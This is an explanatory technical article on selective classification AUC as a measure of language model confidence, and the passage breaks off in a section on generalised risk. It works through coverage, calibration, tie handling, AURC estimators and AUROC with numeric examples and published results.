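# Selective classification AUC as a measure of language model confidence: direct scores, self-consistency and relative confidence compared

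## Confidence scores and the choice to answer or abstain

Selective classification AUC measures how useful a language model's confidence scores are. It is the model's accuracy on the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every share of the questions it could answer. Researchers use it to compare ways of getting confidence scores from models such as GPT-4, which can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) compared three methods on five models: asking the model once for a number, sampling many answers and measuring how far they agree, and asking the model which of two questions it is more confident about.

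Selective classification AUC is meant for situations where a model need not answer every question. Suppose a model gets some multiple-choice questions wrong, and its user can pass any question to a human expert, who is more reliable but slow and expensive. The user wants to catch the model's errors without sending every question to the expert, and so needs some sign of which answers to doubt. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave an earlier example, a disease-diagnosis network that should hand control to doctors when its confidence is low.

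### Answering some questions and passing on the rest

A confidence score is a number attached to an answer, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. It usually lies between 0 and 1, but any number works if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The term "confidence" does not imply that the model feels anything.

The user picks a threshold for the confidence scores. If an answer's score reaches the threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise the model abstains and the question goes to the expert. In practice, the model has usually produced an answer by then, and the software around it withholds that answer. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, and selective risk is the share that are wrong, so the two add up to 1.

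In this example, a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table lists the questions from highest to lowest confidence score, and each row shows what happens if the user sets the threshold at that row's score.

| Confidence score | Answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
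| 0.90 | right | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | right | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | right | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With the threshold at 0.70, the model answers seven questions and gets six right. The expert receives the other three. Two of those would have been errors, and one referral was unnecessary, since the answer with a score of 0.55 was right. The model still gives one wrong answer, because that answer's score of 0.85 is above the threshold.

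Selective accuracy does not always rise as coverage falls. Going from seven answers to four lowers it from 0.86 to 0.75, because the three dropped answers were all correct and the confident mistake remains. On a large test set, each mistake matters less and the curve is smoother. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted one for an image classifier on 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of labelled images. When the classifier had to label every picture, its selective risk was about 0.29. When it could reject the half with the lowest scores, the risk fell to about 0.06. The classifier itself was unchanged, so the whole gain came from using the scores to choose which half to reject.

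### Calibration and separation

A confidence score can be good in two ways. One is calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers a score of 0.8 each, about 80 of them should be right.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Exact scores seldom repeat often enough for anyone to count frequencies score by score, so the calculation sorts answers into bins of similar scores. It then compares each bin's average score with its accuracy:

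ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the accuracy in that bin and confₘ is its average score. The best possible ECE is 0. If the ten questions above are split into two bins of five, the upper bin has an average score of 0.896 and an accuracy of 0.8, while the lower bin has 0.6 for both. The ECE is then half of 0.096, or 0.048, which looks excellent. But if each answer has its own bin, the same scores give an ECE of 0.322, because the accuracy of a single answer can only be 0 or 1. ECE therefore depends on the binning, and it means little when computed on only a few questions.

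The other desirable property of confidence scores is separation, which means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Only this property matters for a threshold, because a threshold splits a ranked list of answers in two, and the ranking alone determines which answers fall on each side.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Shrivastava and colleagues give the standard counterexample, a model that is right half the time and outputs a confidence of 0.5 for every answer. All its answers land in one bin, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.5, so its ECE is 0. But the model answers every question if the threshold is 0.5 or lower, and none if it is higher. A footnote in an earlier paper, *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023), makes the general point that a model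 with any accuracy A is perfectly calibrated if it outputs A every time. In the ten-question example, a constant score of 0.7 would therefore have a better ECE than the scores in the table, 0 against 0.048, but it would not help the model choose which questions to answer.

Separation does not guarantee calibration either. Halving every score in the table leaves the order and every selective accuracy figure unchanged, but it raises the ECE, computed with two bins of five, from 0.048 to 0.326.

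There is a good argument that lack of separation is a worse failure than poor calibration. Someone with a set of labelled questions can repair calibration afterwards by fitting a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies of correct answers, but no rising curve can change the order of the scores. Geifman and colleagues similarly treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks and concentrate on ranking, noting that calibration already has effective solutions. The argument assumes that labelled questions are available and that later questions resemble them. For someone who asks a chatbot one question and reads "0.9" beside the answer, calibration is most of what matters, because they have no curve to correct the number with and no other questions to rank it against.

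### From the reject option to language models

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is several decades older than language models. Pattern recognition engineers called it the reject option. The classic treatment, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes an optimum rule for rejection and relates the probability of error to the probability of rejecting. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate Chow's model by assigning one loss to a wrong answer and another to abstaining. The best policy is then to abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

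Suppose an error costs $100 and the expert charges $35 a question. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected cost of letting it stand is $100 × (1 − p). This exceeds the expert's fee when p is below 0.65, so that is the threshold. With this threshold, seven answers in the table stand, one of them wrong, and three questions go to the expert, for a total cost of $205. Letting every answer stand would cost $300, and sending every question to the expert would cost $350.

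Calibration matters here. With the halved scores, no answer reaches 0.65, so all ten questions go to the expert and the bill is $350, even though the scores rank the answers as well as before. A user who knew about the halving could lower the threshold to 0.325 and pay $205 again. Chow's rule needs either scores that behave as probabilities or enough labelled data to set the threshold.

The penalty for abstaining is not always easy to state, and Franc and colleagues analyse two versions of the problem that do not need one. In one, the user sets the highest acceptable selective risk and seeks as much coverage as possible. In the other, the user sets the coverage and seeks the lowest selective risk, as a clinic might if its experts had time for only a fifth of the cases. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy has the same form in both versions as in the one with a penalty: answer when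 the probability-weighted loss is below a threshold, abstain when it is above, and, if necessary, decide at random when it equals the threshold. A score that only ranks the questions correctly by risk is enough to build such a policy once someone has found the threshold. The clinic can find it easily by counting down the ranked list.

The name "selective classification" comes from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which uses it for classification with a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener split the system into two functions. One assigns a label to every input, and the other determines whether to accept that label. Coverage is the average of the second function over all inputs, and risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. They call the relation between the two the risk-coverage trade-off.

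El-Yaniv and Wiener's theorems concern the best possible trade-off between coverage and accuracy when the candidates the learner considers include a perfect classifier. In that setting, a learner can guarantee zero errors by answering only where all the candidates that fit the training examples agree. Coverage approaches 1 as training examples accumulate if there are finitely many candidates, but with infinitely many, as with classifiers that draw a straight boundary, an unlucky distribution of inputs can force the learner to reject everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener also point out that this best policy does not come from thresholding a score, which was then the common practice. A language model answering exam questions meets none of these conditions, so researchers studying language models score the answers, rank them, and measure the accuracy at each level of coverage.

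Liang and colleagues did this for 30 models in the HELM benchmark, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They computed ECE, by default with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, whereas Guo and colleagues had used bins of equal width. They also reported two selective measures, which were accuracy on the tenth of the examples to which the model assigned the highest probability, and selective classification AUC, the accuracy averaged over all coverages from 0 to 1. They reported these alongside ECE because they found that many models assign lower probabilities to harder examples even when the raw probabilities are wrong. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports both kinds of measure, giving selective accuracy at 80% coverage alongside ECE.

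### Token probabilities and closed models

The scores in HELM were probabilities that the models already computed when generating text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. When the next token is the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence score. This score requires no extra computation, and because it can take any value between 0 and 1, two questions rarely have the same score.

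A token probability is the probability of a particular piece of text. For free-form answers, this can differ considerably from the probability that the answer is correct, because one correct answer may have many wordings that split the probability between them. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem.

The larger obstacle is access to token probabilities. Anyone who has a model's weights can read them, but a company that serves a closed model online decides what its customers receive, which may be only the text. Shrivastava and colleagues reported that, as of November 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude-v1.3 gave access to these probabilities. The standard score was therefore unavailable for the strongest models. A second reason for wanting scores from text alone, according to the 2025 paper, is that most people use language models in a chat window, where asking in words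 is natural.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, another model's can be used to estimate confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) took answers from GPT-4 and confidence scores from Llama 2, a weaker model whose probabilities were available. Each score was Llama 2's confidence in its own answer to the same question. These scores gave a higher AUC than GPT-4's stated confidence on nine of twelve question sets. They suggest this is because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. The method is limited because its scores reflect the difficulty of the question and take no account of which answer GPT-4 gave.

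Text-only methods ask the model questions and use its written replies, including what it writes about its own confidence. They require no second model and no cooperation from the company that provides the model. But a "0.9" in a reply is generated text, and it need not match the probabilities the model computed while writing the reply.

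## How the AUC is computed

Computing the AUC takes two facts about every question in a test set: the confidence score of the model's answer, and whether that answer was right. Start by sorting the answers from the highest score to the lowest. Then, for each k from 1 up to the number of questions n, work out the accuracy on the top k answers. This is the selective accuracy at coverage k/n, written A(k/n). The AUC is the average of these n values:

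AUC = (1/n) · [A(1/n) + A(2/n) + … + A(n/n)]

In the ten-question example above, the ten selective accuracies add up to 8.47, so the AUC is 0.847.

Using selective risk instead of selective accuracy in the same steps gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is 0.153 in the example. Since selective accuracy and selective risk add up to 1, AUC = 1 − AURC. Much of the literature reports AURC, where lower is better. Geifman and colleagues define it as the mean selective risk over all the thresholds that the test set's scores allow. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for language models that state their confidence in words.

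On a large test set the points k/n lie so close together that the average becomes an integral:

AUC = ∫₀¹ A(c) dc

According to Franc and colleagues, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) estimates the selective risk a user should expect if someone picks the coverage c uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The AUC is the selective accuracy to expect in the same situation.

### The floor and the ceiling

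The AUC depends on how many answers are right and where they fall in the ranking. To show the effect of the ranking alone, the table gives the selective accuracy for the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong, in the best possible order, the order in the example, and the worst possible order.

| Answers kept | Perfect order | Example | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
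| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **AUC** | **0.935** | **0.847** | **0.371** |

All three columns end at 0.70, because at full coverage the model answers everything and the scores no longer matter.

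If the scores are random, each of the ten answers is equally likely to be among the top k. The expected selective accuracy is therefore 0.7 for every k, and so is the expected AUC. By the same argument, random scores on any test set give an expected AUC equal to the model's accuracy, a. Researchers treat this as the floor, since a user can always get it by ignoring the model's confidence and abstaining at random. But the AUC falls below the accuracy when scores rank wrong answers above right ones, as in the last column of the table. In the 2023 experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, Llama 2 answered 24% of a set of abstract algebra questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUC of only 18.9%. This suggests its scores were misleading on that set, although with so few right answers, chance has a large effect on the AUC.

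The ceiling also depends only on accuracy. With perfect scores, every right answer comes before every wrong one, so selective accuracy stays at 1 until coverage reaches a. Beyond that point only wrong answers are left to add. The right answers still make up a share a of all questions, so selective accuracy at coverage c is a/c. Adding the two parts of the area gives

AUC = a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a − a ln a = a(1 − ln a)

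where ln is the natural logarithm. Geifman and colleagues derived the equivalent formula for risk. If r is the error rate at full coverage, the lowest possible AURC is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). On their 10,000 test pictures, the exact sum was 0.04802 and the integral gave 0.04800. With only ten questions the approximation is rougher: the exact ceiling is 0.935 and the formula gives 0.950.

A similar calculation for the worst order gives a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a). The next table has all three values for large test sets.

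| Accuracy | Worst order | Random scores | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.500 | 0.847 |
| 0.7 | 0.339 | 0.700 | 0.950 |
| 0.9 | 0.670 | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The gap between the AUC expected from random scores and the highest possible AUC shrinks from 0.347 at an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.095 at an accuracy of 0.9. An AUC is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. For example, random scores give an expected AUC of 0.90 if the model is right 90% of the time, but that AUC is impossible if the model is right half the time.

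For example, in results from 2023, GPT-4 had an average accuracy of 73.5% over twelve question sets, and its stated confidence had an average AUC of 80.5%. Random ranking would be expected to give an average AUC equal to the average accuracy, 73.5%. Perfect ranking would give 94.8%, which is the average of the ceiling formula applied to GPT-4's accuracy on each set. GPT-4's AUC was therefore about a third of the way from random to perfect ranking.

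### Tied scores

The computation so far assumes that no two answers have the same score. Stated confidence scores are often tied, because models repeat a few round numbers. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions. Sorting by score leaves large groups of tied answers in no particular order, so the AUC depends on the method for handling ties.

Shrivastava and colleagues explain the problem with an example. A model gives half its answers a confidence of 1 and gets all of them right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of those right. Its selective accuracy at 75% coverage depends on which of the answers tied at 0.5 are included.

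If tied answers must be kept or dropped together, no threshold gives a coverage of 75%. A threshold of 1 keeps half the answers, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps all of them. To reach at least 75% coverage, the user has to keep every answer, and the accuracy is 75%. If the user can split the tied answers at random, they keep the confident half, which is all correct, and a random half of the rest, which is 50% correct on average. The selective accuracy is then (50 + 12.5)/75, or about 83%.

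The way ties are handled changes the curve and its AUC, even when the answers and scores are the same. Keeping ties together gives a selective accuracy of 1 up to half coverage and 0.75 from there on, for an AUC of 0.875. Splitting them at random makes selective accuracy fall gradually from 1 to 0.75 over the second half of the coverage range, for an AUC of 0.923.

Shrivastava and colleagues split ties by adding a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to every score. As the noise shrinks towards zero, it can no longer change the order of scores that differ, but it still puts equal scores in a random order. Their definition takes the expected selective accuracy over this noise:

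AUC = lim(ε→0) ∫₀¹ E[A(c)] dc

The expected AUC can be calculated without generating the noise. Each answer in a tied block counts as a fraction of a right answer, equal to the share of the block that is right. Suppose the model in the ten-question example had given its top five answers a score of 0.9 and its bottom five a score of 0.6. Four of the top five are right, so the expected selective accuracy is 0.8 for the first five values of k. Three of the bottom five are right, so each of them adds 0.6 of a right answer. The AUC comes to 0.765. Keeping ties together would give 0.750. Both are well below the original 0.847, because the coarse scores don't show which answers within each block deserve more trust.

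There is a good case for splitting ties at random. A clinic whose experts can take exactly a quarter of the cases can send them a random selection from a tied block instead of the whole block, and Franc and colleagues' optimal policies allow this kind of randomisation at the threshold. Keeping ties together effectively reports the accuracy at a higher coverage than the one on the axis. But someone who can only set a threshold in software can't reach the intermediate coverages, so the lower figure from keeping ties together describes their situation better.

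When Franc and colleagues compute AURC from data, they use a different rule and put tied answers in the order in which the inputs appear in the dataset. If that order is unrelated to which answers are right, the rule adds no bias, but it amounts to a single random draw and is noisier than an average over all possible orders. If the file lists easy questions first, the rule raises the AUC because of an ordering that the scores did not produce. A constant score on the ten questions could get any AUC from 0.371 to 0.935, depending on the order of the file. Luo and colleagues state their step-by-step formula for scores without ties, so anyone applying it to stated confidence has to add a tie rule and should report which one.

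GPT-4's average AUC was 78.8% with ties kept together and 80.5% with ties split randomly, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. This is about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's token probabilities, which raised the AUC by 1.6 points, from 80.5% to 82.1%. Token probabilities rarely tie, so the choice of rule should hardly affect their AUC. If Shrivastava and colleagues had kept ties together, they would have reported a gain of roughly 3.3 points.

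AUC figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same tie rule. A mismatch penalises methods with coarse scores and barely affects those with fine-grained scores. Breaking ties with extra information changes the confidence method itself. When Shrivastava and colleagues used Llama 2's probabilities only to order answers to which GPT-4 had given the same score, the AUC rose to 83.0%.

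### Estimating AURC from a limited number of questions

The AURC measured on a test set is an estimate of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) studied how good the usual estimate is and compared it with alternatives.

AURC can be rewritten as a weighted count of errors. In the ten-question example, the wrong answer in fourth place belongs to the top k for every k from 4 to 10, so it adds 1/4 to the selective risk at k = 4, 1/5 at k = 5, and so on down to 1/10 at k = 10. Its total weight is 1.096. The wrong answers in eighth and tenth place have weights of 0.336 and 0.100. The three weights add up to 1.532, and dividing by ten gives the AURC of 0.153 again.

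Let r be an answer's rank counted from the least confident, so that r = n for the most confident answer. Its weight in AURC is Hₙ − Hₙ₋ᵣ, where Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. As the number of questions grows, the weight approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of questions whose scores are no higher than this one's. An answer in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6. The weights average 1 under both formulas, so AURC gives more weight to errors on confident answers without changing the total weight.

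The usual estimate is biased because a finite sample cannot reproduce the highest weights. The weight −ln(1 − G) has no upper limit, but it is only 2.93 for the most confident answer out of ten and 6.10 for the most confident out of 250. Zhou and colleagues show that the sample weights tend to be too high for low-confidence answers and too low for high-confidence ones, which pulls the estimated AUC towards plain accuracy. The estimate is therefore a little too low for scores that separate right from wrong answers well. For the perfect order at an accuracy of 0.7, the estimated AUC is 0.935 with ten questions and 0.949 with 250, against 0.950 in the limit.

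Chance affects the AUC far more than bias does in question sets of ordinary size. If a model gets 175 of 250 questions right and its scores are random and untied, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.03 around its expected value of 0.70. A single result of 0.73 would therefore be weak evidence that the scores contain any information. The uncertainty of a difference between two methods has to be calculated separately, because both methods are usually tested on the same questions.

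Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks at a rate of √(ln n / n), where n is the number of questions, provided that the average squared loss is finite. This is always true when each answer is either right or wrong. The rate is slightly slower than the usual 1/√n, so halving the error of an estimate from 250 questions would take about 1,300 questions instead of 1,000.

The alternatives to the usual estimate differ only in their weights. The table applies each of them to the ten-question example.

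| Estimator | Weight of a wrong answer with rank r | AURC in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate | Hₙ − Hₙ₋ᵣ | 0.153 |
| Logarithmic | −ln(1 − r/(n + 1)) | 0.143 |
| SELE | r/n | 0.110 |
| Twice SELE | 2r/n | 0.220 |

The logarithmic version always gives a lower value than the usual one, but both approach the true AURC as the sample grows, unlike SELE. Franc and colleagues proposed SELE as a stand-in for AURC that is easier to use in training. Its weights rise linearly to at most 1, regardless of the number of questions. They also claimed that twice SELE is never less than the AURC. Zhou and colleagues refute this with an example of five answers in which only the most confident is wrong. The AURC is then 0.457, while twice SELE is 0.4.

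Zhou and colleagues tested the estimators on trained image and text classifiers. They split each test set at random into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared the estimate from each batch with the AURC of the full test set. The usual and logarithmic estimates both converged on the full value. SELE stayed too low, doubled SELE was usually too high, and larger batches did not reliably reduce these errors. Someone who only wants to report a result has little reason to use anything other than the usual estimate, which takes one sort and a running total.

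Small samples are harder to avoid in training. Luo and colleagues train a language model by rewarding each right answer with its weight and penalising each wrong answer by the same amount. Ranking the entire dataset at every step would take too much compute, so they pool the answers sampled for several questions in one training batch and rank those. Because the batch is small, the weights are flatter than they would be in the full ranking.

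### Integration grids and pooled question sets

The AUC depends on which coverages are averaged, even when the scores, answers and tie rule are the same. In the ten-question example, averaging over only five coverages (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0) gives 0.807 instead of 0.847. These five include the dip at 0.4 but leave out the perfect values at 0.1 and 0.3.

Another difference comes from the left end of the curve. Selective accuracy is undefined at zero coverage because there are no answers to average, so the measured curve starts at 1/n. Software that uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines and measures the area underneath, covers only the range from 1/n to 1. In the ten-question example this area is 0.762, much lower than the AUC, because a tenth of the range is missing. The area under the risk curve is 0.138, so the two areas add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Dividing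 each by 0.9, the width of the range, gives 0.846 and 0.154, almost the same as the simple averages. With 250 questions only 0.4% of the range is missing, but even that can matter when two methods differ by less than a point.

In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) use the trapezoidal rule with this correction and note that it makes their AURC values slightly larger than the uncorrected area. They classified 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, using one image model alone and an ensemble that averaged its probabilities with those of a second model. They divided the images into five parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other four.

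Their results also show how much pooling can matter. When they computed AURC separately on each part and averaged the results, the single model had 0.0045 and the ensemble 0.0022; when they ranked all the predictions together, the figures were 0.0072 and 0.0020. The ensemble's AURC is about half the single model's with averaging and less than a third of it with pooling. Albzour and Lam attribute the discrepancy to calibration, which they had fitted separately for each part. A score of 0.95 need not mean the same thing in different parts, but a pooled ranking compares scores across parts directly. They base their statistical claims on the separate values.

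For language models, pooling usually means combining question sets of different difficulty, which can raise or lower the AUC. Suppose a model gets 90% of one set right and 50% of another set of the same size, with scores that are random within each set. The separate AUCs are 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. If every score on the easy set is higher than every score on the hard set, the pooled AUC is 0.839. The extra 0.139 comes entirely from ranking the easy set above the hard one. If every score on the hard set were higher instead, the pooled AUC would be 0.561.

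Which figure is more useful depends on the questions the model will face. A general assistant receives a mix of easy and hard subjects, so its users benefit if it is less confident on the hard ones. A hospital that asks only medical questions gains nothing from a model being less confident on medicine than on common sense. Shrivastava and colleagues computed the AUC separately for each of their twelve sets, with up to 250 questions in each, and took the plain average. Each set therefore counts equally, however many questions it has, and a method does not score higher for being less confident on harder subjects.

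## What the AUC rewards, and how it differs from other measures

The AUC penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it, because AURC is the weighted error rate that Zhou and colleagues described. If t is a mistake's position in the ranking, from 0 for the most confident answer to 1 for the least confident, its weight adds up its effect on selective risk at every coverage c from t to 1:

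∫ₜ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln t

The table gives this weight at several positions.

| Position of the mistake | Weight in AURC |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4.61 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 |
| Top 37% | 1.00 |
| Middle | 0.69 |
| Top 90% | 0.11 |
| Bottom | 0.00 |

The top tenth of the ranking carries a third of the total weight, and the bottom half carries only 15%. Moving mistakes from the 60th percentile of confidence to the 20th therefore raises the AUC much less than keeping them out of the top few percent.

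These weights suit a user who is equally likely to choose any coverage, since AURC is then the expected selective risk, as Franc and colleagues point out. A developer who publishes confidence scores for many unknown users is roughly in this position. But the order within the top half makes no difference to a clinic that will always let the model answer at least half the questions. The clinic could average selective risk only over coverages from 0.5 to 1, which would give every mistake in the top half the same weight, 1.39. In general, if c₀ is the lowest coverage the user would accept, the weight is −ln(max(t, c₀)) / (1 − c₀). Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) derive the same capped weights for a training loss in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*. They object that AURC gives extremely large weights to high-confidence examples even though the order among those examples usually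 means little.

A few confident mistakes can dominate the result on question sets of ordinary size. Moving one wrong answer from the middle of the ranking to the top lowers the AUC by 2.2 percentage points with 250 questions and by 4.5 points with 100. Coarse scores limit this effect. If half of all answers share the top score, a mistake among them gets the average weight of that half, 1.69, because the scores don't rank it above the others.

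### AUROC

The most common alternative is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every confidence threshold, this curve plots the share of right answers that reach it against the share of wrong answers that do. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one and 0.5 if the scores are random, whatever the model's accuracy.

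The next table compares the selective accuracy of two rankings of ten answers, each with seven right and three wrong. The wrong answers are at ranks 1, 9 and 10 in the first ranking, and at ranks 5, 7 and 8 in the second.

| Answers kept | Errors at 1, 9, 10 | Errors at 5, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
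| 7 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **AUC** | **0.676** | **0.834** |
| **AUROC** | **0.667** | **0.667** |

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Both rankings put the right answer first in 14 of them, so both have an AUROC of 0.667. Their AUCs differ by 0.158, almost entirely because of the mistake at rank 1. Swapping a wrong answer with the right answer just below it raises the AUROC by 1/21 wherever it happens in the ranking, but it raises the AUC by 0.1 at the top and by 0.011 at the bottom.

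The first ranking has an AUC below 0.7, the value expected from random scores, although its AUROC is well above 0.5. A single confident mistake can therefore bring AUC below the model's accuracy even when the scores tend to rank right answers above wrong ones. On the abstract algebra questions, Llama 2's AUC was below its accuracy and its AUROC was also below chance, at 0.424. AUC and AUROC also rank the methods differently at one point in the 2025 comparison.

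Which ranking is better depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants the model to answer eight questions in ten gets 88% right with the first ranking and 63% with the second, even though the second has the much higher AUC. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that when two risk-coverage curves cross, each can be better at some coverage, and the area under them cannot show this. For users who need a particular accuracy, they also measure the highest coverage at which the model reaches it. For a target of 80%, that coverage is 0.8 with the first ranking and 0.6 with the second. For a target of 90%, it is 0.4 with the second ranking, while the first does not reach 90% at any coverage.

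### Accuracy and ranking in one number

The AUC also depends heavily on how many answers are right. In the 2023 experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.889 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and 0.551 on abstract algebra. GPT-4 answered 83.6% of the first set correctly and 48.0% of the second, and this difference in accuracy accounts for most of the gap in AUC.

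Geifman and colleagues proposed the excess AURC to make results on different problems comparable. It subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the model's accuracy, so that perfect scores always get 0:

Excess AURC = AURC − AURC* = a(1 − ln a) − AUC

Here a is the accuracy and AURC* is the AURC of perfect scores. With this correction, perfect scores have an excess AURC of zero at any accuracy, but the value for random scores still depends on accuracy. It is −a ln a, which is 0.35 at an accuracy of 0.5 and 0.09 at an accuracy of 0.9. A very accurate model therefore gets a low excess AURC even if its scores are random.

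Cattelan and Silva fix this by dividing by the excess AURC of random scores. The result is the normalised AURC:

Normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (1 − a − AURC*)

It is 0 for perfect scores and 1 for random ones. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of the possible gain that the scores achieve, (AUC − a)/(−a ln a). The table shows these measures for GPT-4's stated confidence on three question sets.

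| | TruthfulQA | Conceptual physics | Abstract algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.836 | 0.813 | 0.480 |
| AUC | 0.889 | 0.819 | 0.551 |
| Excess AURC | 0.097 | 0.162 | 0.281 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Share of possible gain | 35% | 4% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.665 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

GPT-4's confidence scores on physics were barely better than random, yet they did much better than its algebra scores on the AUC and the excess AURC. The high physics AUC came almost entirely from GPT-4's accuracy. Physics ranks last on both the normalised AURC and the AUROC. The algebra result is uncertain because that set has only 100 questions. At an accuracy of 0.48, the AUC of random untied scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, and GPT-4's AUC on algebra was 0.071 above its accuracy.

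For a fixed set of answers, the AUC, the excess AURC and the normalised AURC rank confidence methods in the same order, because each is a linear function of the others. They can disagree only when accuracy differs, as it does between models, question sets, or methods that also change the answers.

Cattelan and Silva's results show that AURC can largely reflect accuracy. They tested 84 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used the probability of the predicted label as the confidence score. EfficientNet-V2-XL, one of the more accurate networks, had a worse normalised AURC (0.44) than the older and less accurate VGG16 (0.18). Its selective risk never fell below 5%, and at low coverage the risk rose as the network classified fewer pictures. Rescaling the network's raw outputs before computing the score cut its normalised AURC to 0.17 and allowed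 it to reach an error rate of 2% while classifying 55% of the pictures. Once all 84 networks used the best available score of this kind, ranking them by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

It is still reasonable to report the AUC, because a user who has to choose a system wants few wrong answers, and both accuracy and ranking contribute to that. In the 2023 results, Llama 2's token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.650 for GPT-4's stated confidence. But GPT-4 had the higher AUC, 0.805 against 0.731, because it answered many more questions correctly. A user choosing between the two would have done better with GPT-4. In the extreme case, a model that answers one question in a hundred correctly and ranks that answer first has an AUROC of 1 and an AUC of about 0.05.

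Because the AUC depends on both accuracy and ranking, it also shows when a method improves one but worsens the other. Shrivastava and colleagues tried to get more varied confidence scores from GPT-4 by making its sampling more random. The AUC did not improve, because the model's accuracy fell. AUROC alone would not have reflected that drop in accuracy.

The AUROC or the normalised AURC is better for evaluating the scores alone, such as whether they separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Reporting the AUC together with the accuracy serves both purposes, since readers can compute the share of the possible gain from the two.

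### Generalised risk and AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept that one number should cover both accuracy and ranking, but reject the weights in AURC. They trace the problem to the denominator of selective risk, which counts only the questions the model answers. Their generalised risk divides the number of wrong answers the model gives by the total number of questions, including those it declines to answer. In the ten-question example with a threshold of 0.70, the model answers seven questions and gets one wrong, so the selective risk is 1/7, or 0.14, and the generalised risk is 1/10.

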